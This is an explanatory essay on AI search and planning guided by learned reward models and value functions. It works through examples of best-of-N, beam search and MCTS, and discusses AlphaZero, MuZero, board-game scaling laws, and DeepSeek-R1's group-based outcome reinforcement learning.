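# Search and planning guided by learned reward models

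## What searching with a learned scorer means

Guided search is a family of methods in which an AI system tries several continuations of a game, a proof or a chain of reasoning, and uses a trained network to choose which of them to extend or keep. The approach grew out of computer chess, where for decades programs looked ahead through millions of positions and rated them with formulas that experts had tuned by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that replaced these formulas with a neural network. Researchers have since applied the approach to language models, which can write many solutions to one problem, and to robots, which can compare many movements before making one.

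All of these systems use test-time compute, which is computation on a single problem after training. The question is whether using more of it for search keeps making an agent more capable when a trained network scores the candidates. Drawing more candidates raises the chance of finding a good one, but also the chance that a bad one happens to score well. Past a certain point, a higher score can go with a worse true result, which is known as overoptimisation. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ask the practical question of when to stop widening the search.

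### The parts of a search

A school algebra problem used as an example in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. A solver can call the numerator x, write x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiply to get 5x = 6x − 14, and find x = 14.

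The policy is the network that proposes actions or text, in this case a language model that writes the next line of the solution. Without search, the policy writes one line after another and returns whatever it has written.

A scorer is any learned network that rates a state, a step, a plan or an answer. Scorers come in several kinds, and the differences matter later. A reward model is a scorer that has learned to predict reward or human preference; given the complete solution above, it might output 0.9. A value function predicts the total reward still to come from a given state. In the notation of the textbook by Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, the value of a state s under a policy π is

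V_π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) | s₀ = s ],

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s and the average E runs over everything that may happen when π chooses the actions. In the algebra problem the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a half-written solution is then simply the probability that it ends correctly, as Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) point out in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. This probability depends on who finishes the solution. The same three lines can be worth 0.9 with a strong policy and 0.4 with a weak one.

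A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning, whereas an outcome-trained reward model learns only from the final result. The name covers two different quantities. Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, so their PRM predicts whether a step is correct. They multiply the step probabilities to score a whole solution (five steps at 0.95 each give about 0.77). *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead has the language model finish the solution many times from each step and trains the PRM on how often it succeeds, which makes the PRM in effect a value function. The two quantities can differ. For example, "2/5 is the same as 4/10" is a correct line in the algebra problem, but it brings the solution no closer to 14.

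Yu and colleagues argue that it is better to rank unfinished solutions by their chance of ending correctly, and that a scorer can learn this chance by training on outcomes, without labels for single steps. Suppose that ten sampled solutions share the same first two lines and that seven of them end in the right answer. If the scorer must give those two lines a single number, the one that minimizes the squared error against the ten results (1 or 0) is 0.7. This is the share of solutions that succeeded, so it estimates the value of the two lines, meaning the chance that a solution starting with them ends correctly.

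An exact check differs from all of these because it cannot be wrong about the stated goal. The rules of chess are an exact check on whether a position is checkmate, and a proof checker is one on whether a formal proof is valid. In the algebra problem, substitution is an exact check: 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, and 14/35 = 2/5. An exact check can still be narrow. Lightman and colleagues note that grading by final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. A PRM covers the reasoning but can be biased or badly calibrated because it is a learned model, as *VeriGate* (2026) stresses. Many search procedures can use either. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025), for instance, scores each response from 0 to 1 with a function that can be a ground-truth verifier or a learned reward model.

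The last part is a world model, a learned network that predicts the result of an action. The algebra problem does not need one, because writing a line only adds that line to the page. A robot choosing how to push a mug has to predict where the mug will end up instead of actually pushing it.

### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is best-of-N. The policy writes N complete answers independently, the scorer rates each one, and the system keeps the highest-rated. The scorer rates only complete answers, and it can rank the wrong ones in any order as long as a correct one comes out on top. Snell and colleagues use a variant that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order. For example, three solutions that end in 14 and score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 beat a single solution that ends in 42 and scores 0.9.

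Beam search uses the scorer before solutions are complete. In the version used by Snell and colleagues, with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the policy generates 16 candidate first steps, the scorer rates them, and the system keeps the best four. The policy then generates four next steps from each, giving 16 new candidates, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. Best-of-N is the special case with one round, in which the single step is the whole answer. Beam search avoids using computation to finish solutions that began badly, but the scorer must rank unfinished work, and the system can't return to a beginning it has discarded. Lookahead search refines this method by having the policy generate a few more steps before the scorer rates the current one, so that the rating is based on more evidence.

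Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a branch it has neglected. It grows a tree of possible continuations through many passes from the root to a new node and back, each of which is one simulation. A simulation has four stages:

1. Select. Starting at the root, walk down the existing tree, at each node taking the branch that looks best or that has had too little attention.
2. Expand. At the edge of the tree, add a new node, for example a next step that the policy writes.
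3. Evaluate. Estimate how good the new node is. Classic MCTS plays on at random to the end and takes the result, as the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes; versions with a learned scorer read the estimate from the network.
4. Back up. Carry the estimate back along the path, and update the visit count and the average value of every node on it.

The balance between "looks best" and "too little attention" is a formula. In the form that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, each branch gets the number

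Q + c · P · √n / (1 + m),

where Q is the average value found below the branch, P the probability that the policy gives it, n the number of visits to the parent node, m the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Take c = 1 and two branches with the same average value of 0.50, after 16 visits to the parent. One has probability 0.6 and 15 visits, and gets 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.65. The other has probability 0.4 and one visit, and gets 0.50 + 0.4 × 4/2 = 1.30. The next simulation goes to the neglected branch. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero-style programs such as the one in *AlphaViT* (2024) play the most visited move. MCTS needs more from its scorer than an order. It averages the scores, so it needs them on a common scale across very different unfinished states.

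Model-predictive control (MPC) is the usual choice for machines that act in the physical world, and Murphy groups it with MCTS among the methods that plan at the moment of decision. The system generates several short action sequences, such as the next ten movements of a robot arm. A world model predicts where each sequence leads, and a scorer rates the predictions. The system then executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again, so a wrong prediction about the tenth movement may be corrected before the arm reaches it. The plan nearly always ends before the task is done, so the scorer has to rate an unfinished state that exists only as the world model's prediction.

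### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose the policy can begin the algebra problem in three ways and continue each in two ways. The scores in the table are invented. The correct answer is 14.

| First step | Score of the step | Finished answer | Score of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.70 | 7 (forgets to double the 7) | 0.50 |
| | | −14 (sign slip) | 0.10 |
| Ratio: numerator 2k, denominator 5k, so 5k = 6k − 7 | 0.60 | 14 (k = 7, doubled) | 0.90 |
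| | | 35 (gives the denominator) | 0.20 |
| Misreading: denominator is 3(x − 7) | 0.30 | 42 (clean algebra from a wrong start) | 0.60 |
| | | 21 (wrong start and a slip) | 0.25 |

Greedy search takes the highest-scoring step at each level. Here it starts with the equation (0.70), then takes the higher-scoring of the two answers below it and returns 7.

Best-of-3 doesn't use the middle column and depends on what the policy writes. Suppose the policy rarely uses the ratio, and its three complete solutions end in 7, −14 and 42. The scorer rates them 0.50, 0.10 and 0.60, so the system returns 42. This is partly bad luck. If the policy reaches 14 in one solution out of ten, three draws miss it about 73% of the time (0.9³), while thirty draws miss it about 4% of the time.

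A beam search of width two looks at all three beginnings, drops the misreading, extends the equation and the ratio, compares 7, −14, 14 and 35, and returns 14. This toy example makes beam search look slightly better than it is, because with a real language model the first steps are sampled, so beam search can also fail to draw the ratio.

If the scorer mistakenly gave 35 a score of 0.95 instead of 0.20, greedy choice and best-of-3 would return the same answers as before, because greedy choice never opens that branch and best-of-3 never drew that answer. Beam search does reach 35 and would return it. MCTS would too, after giving 35 a growing share of its visits. A larger best-of-N would also return 35 as soon as one of its samples ended there. Methods that examine more candidates are more exposed to this kind of error.

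An error in the score of an unfinished step has a different effect. If the score for 35 returns to 0.20 and the score of the ratio step drops from 0.60 to 0.20, the beam search discards the ratio at the first level, keeps the misreading, and returns 42. Best-of-N cannot make this mistake at any N because it never uses step scores. MCTS can make it early on and then recover, because its bonus eventually sends simulations back to the ratio, where the 0.90 raises the average.

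| | Greedy choice | Best-of-3 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Answer 35 overrated (0.95) | 7 | 42 | 35 |
| Ratio step underrated (0.20) | 7 | 42 | 42 |

An exact check at the end would fix only part of this. Substituting 35 shows that it is wrong (3 × 35 − 7 is 98, and 35/98 is not 2/5), and the system could then fall back on 14. The check would also reject 42, but it could not recover a branch that the beam search had already discarded.

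### Three uses of search

People who say that a model "uses search" can mean three different things, and arguments about the future of search often slide between them.

One is search at test time, as in the toy tree. The policy and the scorer stay fixed. Each search runs for a single problem and its results are discarded after the answer is produced, so a wrong score affects only that answer.

Search can also produce training data. The system searches at length, keeps the good solutions, and trains the policy to produce them directly. AlphaZero, for example, trains its policy to match the move probabilities from its own search. A wrong score can do lasting damage in this case, because training builds the error into the network. Wei and colleagues likewise distinguish a reward that steers one search from a reward that changes the model's parameters. A policy trained on search results does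 not have to search when people use it.

The remaining use involves no separate search program. A language model writes a long chain of reasoning in which it tries an approach, tests the result, gives up and starts again. Developers can train this behavior with outcome RL, reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for the correctness of its final result. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) calls such reasoning "internal" test-time scaling and sampling or verifier-guided methods "external". In the vocabulary above, such a model is a policy run alone, because nothing outside it picks among the continuations, though its text may read much like a record of a tree search. A system can also combine the uses, for example by sampling sixteen long chains of reasoning and applying best-of-N to them.

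### Four views and the questions between them

In board games, a policy, a scorer and a tree search improved one another over many rounds. Supporters of explicit search expect the same loop to work in mathematics, programming and eventually other fields.

A competing view is that models will learn to search within their own written reasoning. Under this view, outcome RL trains them to recognize when to branch and when to backtrack, so an external program that prunes their steps adds overhead but little benefit.

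Others emphasize planning inside a learned model of the world. An agent acting in the physical world cannot try every option for real, so it has to search through predicted outcomes. In this view, the lack of good predictions limits search.

The most sceptical view is that more search keeps producing more correct answers only where results can be checked, for example with a proof checker or a set of tests. On this view, search guided only by a learned scorer eventually finds wrong answers that the scorer rates highly.

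These views differ on three questions. The first is whether learned scorers stay reliable when search optimises against them. If they do not, the sceptics are right that only exact checks can support very large searches. The second is whether step-by-step guided search beats independent sampling when both use the same amount of compute. Tree search is worth the added complexity only if the scores of unfinished steps are good enough to justify the compute spent on them. The third is whether search can keep improving the network that guides it in fields that, unlike games, have no rules for deciding who won. Repeating AlphaZero's loop in those fields depends on this.

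## The case for explicit search: what board games showed

Supporters of explicit search argue that a policy trained to copy human games or proofs has no obvious way to become much better than the people it copies. Search lets a system try moves nobody has shown it and score the positions they lead to, so it can find a better move than its policy would have played. It can then train the policy on that move.

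Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the argument its most general form in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in the history of AI, methods that could use ever more computation kept beating methods that built in human knowledge, and he named search and learning as the two families of methods that can use more computation in this way. Noam Brown came to a similar view through poker, where he and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at the two-player game. In a 2024 talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. His example covers only one game, and he has since worked at OpenAI on language models that reason at length in text, so it supports test-time compute in general more than tree search.

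David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence on the view that human data can take AI only so far. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that in an interview he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, the company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that gets all its knowledge from its own experience, with no pre-training.

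The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and had hired six senior "cofounders" by September, four of them from DeepMind, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It will train on Google's cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By early October 2026 it seems to have published no experiments. Its public statements stress reinforcement learning and world models more than tree search, so even a success might not settle the question of search. The evidence for this view still comes mostly from games.

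### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero uses a single network as both policy and scorer. Given a position s, the network outputs a probability for each move, which is the policy, and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result of the game. Training starts from random weights, so at first both outputs are noise.

To choose a move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations of MCTS. The rule that picks a branch at each node goes by the name PUCT, and the formula given earlier is a simple version of it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, print the full rule, which selects the move a with the highest

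Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √N / (1 + N(s,a)) · [1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)].

Q and P mean the same as before, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total for all moves from s. The square bracket replaces the earlier constant c. It rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 after 800 visits, so the increase makes little difference at this scale, but a search of 20,000 simulations would explore noticeably more.

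Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has made 100 visits. The bracketed term is then 1.255, and √100 is 10. The other numbers are invented, and values are rescaled so that 0 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win.

| Move | Policy P | Visits | Average value Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 12.55 × 0.60 / 71 = 0.11 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.50 | 12.55 × 0.30 / 25 = 0.15 | 0.65 |
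| C | 0.10 | 6 | 0.58 | 12.55 × 0.10 / 7 = 0.18 | 0.76 |

The next simulation goes to C, a move to which the policy gave a low probability but whose first six visits returned good values. Suppose it ends in a position that the network values at only 0.30. The average for C drops to (6 × 0.58 + 0.30) / 7 = 0.54, and its total drops to about 0.70. That total is still the highest of the three, so C gets another visit. After a few more low values, the search would return to B.

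When the 800 simulations are finished, the program looks at how often it visited each move. If the counts are 300, 100 and 400, the search probabilities π are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.50. The program picks its move according to these numbers and stores them. Both sides play this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For every stored position, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss that Silver and colleagues give:

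(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term pulls the policy's probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π. With p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the π above, this term equals 1.49, and it would fall to 0.97 if p equalled π. Most of the correction goes to move C, which the policy rated at 0.10 and the search at 0.50. The last term keeps the weights small (its c is a separate constant).

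This works only if the searched probabilities are better than the raw ones. They should be, because the policy computes the raw probabilities from the current position alone, whereas the search also evaluates hundreds of positions that could follow. Some of these are easier to judge because a fight over a piece has ended, and some are finished games, where the rules give the true result and no estimate is needed. Averaging many estimates also cancels part of their error. In a two-player game like chess, MCTS approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but no theorem guarantees an improvement after 800 simulations with a bad value function. Early in training, the only reliable information comes from the ends of games. The network first learns to judge positions close to the end, which lets the search judge slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the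 opening.

The search also uses most of the computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and only 64 newer-generation TPUs to train the network on those games.

### Strength with and without the search

AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, introduced this method in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

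The most important comparison for search is between AlphaGo Zero and its own network playing without search. Playing strength is measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of 10 to 1. AlphaGo Zero with search rated about 5,185. The same network, simply playing the move it gave the highest probability, rated about 3,055, which is below the version that beat Lee Sedol. Under the Elo formula, this gap of 2,130 points means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, though that figure is an extrapolation. The gap remained after the network had trained for weeks to match its own search, so searching during play still added a great deal to what the network had learned from search.

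AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with one algorithm and almost the same settings. In matches of 100 games at one minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. Before it, each game had seemed to need its own kind of program.

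AlphaZero won at chess while examining about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Its policy ruled out most moves before the search explored them, and its value function evaluated the rest better than Stockfish's hand-tuned formula could. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than either opponent did. The learned scorer therefore made each unit of search more useful, which is the main argument for combining learned scoring with search.

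### MuZero: search without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game, but most real tasks have no explicit rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this with MuZero. They note that AlphaZero's search relied on the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognize the end of a game. MuZero replaces all three uses with one learned model, which has three connected parts.

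The representation function turns the program's observations, such as the last eight Go boards, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, just as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. The search then runs much as before, except that each new node in the tree is a hidden state. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves and continue past the end of the game, but the policy soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur.

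The program trains on recorded play. It takes a real position, computes its hidden state, and feeds the next five real actions through the dynamics function one at a time. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened: the reward with the real reward, the policy with the search's visit counts at that point, and the value with the later result. The hidden state does not have to resemble a Go board and can omit anything irrelevant to rewards, values and good moves, so the model does not have to predict every pixel of a video game.

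MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with less computation per node of the search tree. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The previous best program, which used no search, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists successors to MuZero for environments with chance events, for complex sets of actions, and for learning from stored data.

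MuZero's search did not use the rules of the game, but the program still trained on millions of real games and their actual results. In chess, it learned to value positions from the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there it learned partly from its own estimates. Its training target combined the real rewards over a limited number of steps with the search's estimate of everything after that.

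### How much strength does compute buy?

If search and learning are the general way forward, performance should keep rising as compute grows, preferably at a predictable rate. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested this on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Snapshots trained on the same board size then played each other, 1,024 games per pair. Jones anchored the ratings to an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards.

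For each board size, Jones took the best rating achieved at each level of training compute. These curves start flat at random play, rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and go flat again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times more compute adds about 500 Elo. Each extra row and column raises the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold, so a 9×9 board needs about 7⁶ (nearly 120,000) times as much as a 3×3 board. The curves for small boards also predicted those for larger ones, with an error that shrank quickly as he added more small boards to the fit.

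A player with twice the compute of its opponent wins roughly two games in three. Jones points out that this matches a very crude model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws has the highest number two-thirds of the time. This model is best-of-N with a perfect scorer, and it suggests, though only loosely, that a stronger player is one that has sampled more strategies and kept the best.

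Jones varied the size of the search tree during play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node.

Suppose a program took 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations to train and evaluates 225 positions per move. If one evaluation takes 10⁷ operations, a move takes 2.25 billion. A program with ten times the training and a network of the same size needs only 225/15 = 15 positions per move to play equally well, or 0.15 billion operations. With a hundred times the training, it needs one position, so it doesn't search at all. Moving from the first program to the second takes an extra 9 × 10¹⁶ operations of training and saves 2.1 billion per move, so the totals break even after about 43 million moves, or roughly a million games at 40 moves each. Searching therefore takes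 far less total compute for one important match, while extra training takes less for a public server with millions of users.

Supporters of search can cite this result as evidence that a modest program with a large search can match one that would be too expensive to train. Opponents can cite it as evidence that enough training makes search unnecessary, and later researchers did train networks to play strong chess without any search. Jones's curves also show that, for any one snapshot of a network, strength rises with the size of the tree and then levels off. Search can therefore substitute for training only over a range, and a weak network can't reach arbitrary strength by searching with a reasonable amount of compute.

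The rate of 500 Elo doesn't hold for every game. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. They measured a player's strength as a number γ, where the player's expected score is its own γ divided by the sum of both players' γ. In both games, γ grew as compute to the power 0.55, compared with an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex in their reading of Jones's data.

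| | Connect Four | Pentago | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for training compute | 0.55 | 0.55 | about 1.3 |
| Elo gained from ten times the compute | 220 | 220 | about 500 |
| Expected score against an opponent with a tenth of the compute | 78% | 78% | about 95% |
| Exponent for network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | not measured |

Neumann and Gros don't know why the slope is so much steeper for Hex. The reason may be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider while they only widened theirs. They also found that the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.62, so with ten times the compute, the network should be about four times larger. Training should stop well before the network has finished improving. If this trend from two simple games extends to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, their original networks were far too small for the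 compute DeepMind used to train them.

Larger networks did not always play better, even in games whose rules are known exactly. In a follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, an African game of sowing seeds. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents with other settings became stronger still, so the decline was not a result of reaching perfect play. Neumann and Gros attribute it to how often late positions recur in the training data. In Connect Four, the possible positions keep branching out, so any particular late position is rare. Games of checkers and Oware converge on a small set of endings, so the same late positions appear often. The larger networks predicted these endings better and the important early positions worse. Self-play determines which positions the scorer learns about,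 and these may not be the ones that matter most.

### The objection from MuZero's own experiments

DeepMind's own results with MuZero pose a more serious challenge to the case for search. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how MuZero's strength depended on the length of its search after training. In Go, where training had used about 0.1 seconds per move, strength kept rising as searches lengthened to 10 seconds, and the learned model did as well as the true rules. In Atari, the gains were slight and stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero already did well there with one simulation, which amounts to playing the move the policy ranks highest. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go.

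Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, then investigated where MuZero's strength came from. They used eight tasks: three Atari-style games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and the control of three simulated bodies. They switched deep search on and off separately for computing the training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

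| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and the final test | 100% |

Of the 53 points between the first row and the last, search during training accounts for about 44 and search in the final test for about 10. Only two tasks gained strongly from search in the test: Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum). Searching only two steps ahead during training produced reasonable policies even in Go and Sokoban.

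More search after training could even lower scores. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations, the median score across the tasks they tested fell 4.7 points below the normal program's. An inaccurate learned model might explain this, so they replaced it with the true simulator. Scores then rose with more simulations in nearly every task, but the typical gain was only about 2 points. In Ms. Pac-Man the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

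Another experiment suggests that the scorer, here a value function, is a source of error. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so a five-step search tries each one once and picks the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy with no search. The value function probably misjudged positions that follow from bad moves, sometimes rating them too high, because it was trained on few of them. MCTS avoids most of these errors because the policy keeps the search close to positions the value function was trained on.

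Search didn't help much in unfamiliar situations either. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. These results weaken the hope that search will carry a system well beyond its training. Hamrick and colleagues argue that if the policy and value function fail in a new setting, search guided by them fails too, and that if they work there, it's unclear how much the search is needed.

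Supporters of search can reasonably reply that most of these tasks reward quick reactions more than long plans. Hamrick and colleagues acknowledge that popular test environments may not demand sophisticated reasoning. Go does demand it, and search helped a great deal there at test time. The dilemma also leaves out the middle ground, where a network is good enough to guide a search but still makes mistakes that a search can catch. AlphaGo Zero's network was in this position, and search added 2,130 Elo. The benefits of search during training should count too, since the median agent in the table loses about half of its score when trained without deep search.

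The experiments give good support to the claim that search is a strong source of training targets across quite different tasks. The claim that an agent should search at length before each decision has strong support in board games but little in the other tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tried. We can't tell from experiments on games whether writing a proof or a computer program is more like Go or Ms. Pac-Man in this respect.

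### What games supply

Board games gave AlphaZero four things that most other tasks lack.

- Known rules. The search could work out exactly what position each move led to, at any depth and at almost no cost. MuZero shows that a learned model can sometimes do this job, but its predictions held up over long searches in Go and less clearly in Atari.
- Few legal moves. Connect Four allows at most 7 moves per turn, Pentago at most 288, and Go at most 361 points to play on. With 800 simulations, a search can visit every promising move many times. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰ possible ways to write a line of ten pieces, so its search sees only what its policy happens to propose.
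- An exact result. The rules decide who won, so every finished game corrects the value function with a label that can't be wrong. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, gets such labels from a proof checker, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan or an essay. Even exact results don't make the scorer reliable everywhere, since people have found positions that strong Go programs badly misjudge.
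- Unlimited self-play. Jones trained an agent to perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board in under three hours on a single graphics card, and each card could play about 1,000 evaluation games per second. Self-play also provides an opponent of equal strength at every stage, so the results stay informative. A robot or a medical researcher has to wait for the world to respond, and a failed trial may be expensive.

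MuZero relaxed the need for known rules, but only inside the search. The need for unlimited, easily generated experience may be the hardest to get around. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If they're right, no simulator of the wider world will supply experience as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero, and an agent will have to gather much of its experience in real time.

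## The case for models that learn to search in their own reasoning

A language model's own text can include some of the searching that AlphaZero leaves to a separate program. Suppose that a model working on the algebra problem forgets to double the 7 and arrives at x = 7. It substitutes 7 back into the fraction, gets 7/14 instead of 2/5, looks for the mistake and corrects its answer to 14. The model has tried an answer, checked it and backtracked without using a search tree or a separate scorer.

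Supporters of this view expect outcome RL to make that behavior routine. The most detailed evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described two models. It trained R1-Zero with outcome RL alone. R1 also learned from curated examples and reward models, which made its text more readable and its skills broader. R1-Zero is the cleaner test of the view because DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of how to reason.

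### Turning a group of answers into a training signal

DeepSeek started with a pretrained language model of 671 billion parameters and gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a rule can check. The model wrote 16 complete solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed the tests, and an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers, but the individual reasoning steps were not scored.

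The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the 16 solutions with each other. If solution i earned the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The table works this out for a reward of 1 or 0, leaving out the reward for format.

| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
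|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

Outcome RL strongly reinforces rare successes, but the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. This training can therefore only build on solutions the model already finds occasionally.

Training next makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Each solution contributes

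min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

to the quantity that training maximizes. Here ρ is the solution's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 10, DeepSeek's setting for the first RL stage of R1, a good solution stops earning extra credit once it is 11 times as likely as before. The KL term penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Its weight β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal.

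All parts of a solution share one advantage. If a solution contains a wrong turn that is later caught and corrected, training reinforces the wrong turn along with the correction. This assigns credit very crudely on a single problem. But R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions in training (10,400 steps of 512 each). Across that many, wrong turns also appear in failed solutions, while successful checks appear more often in correct ones, so the net effect should favor checking.

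GRPO also doesn't use a value function. The older method it replaces, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains one that is usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek objects partly to the extra computation, but also argues that when a model revises its own work, the outcome is hard to predict from a partial answer. The solution that had reached x = 7, for example, looked wrong at that point but ended correctly. If DeepSeek is right, beam search has the same problem, because it could discard such a solution just before the model repaired it.

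DeepSeek compared the two methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse at the usual setting of λ, a parameter that controls how much training relies on the value function's later estimates. It nearly caught up at λ = 1, where training uses the actual result and the value function serves only as a baseline. This fits the argument, though the comparison covers one task and one model.

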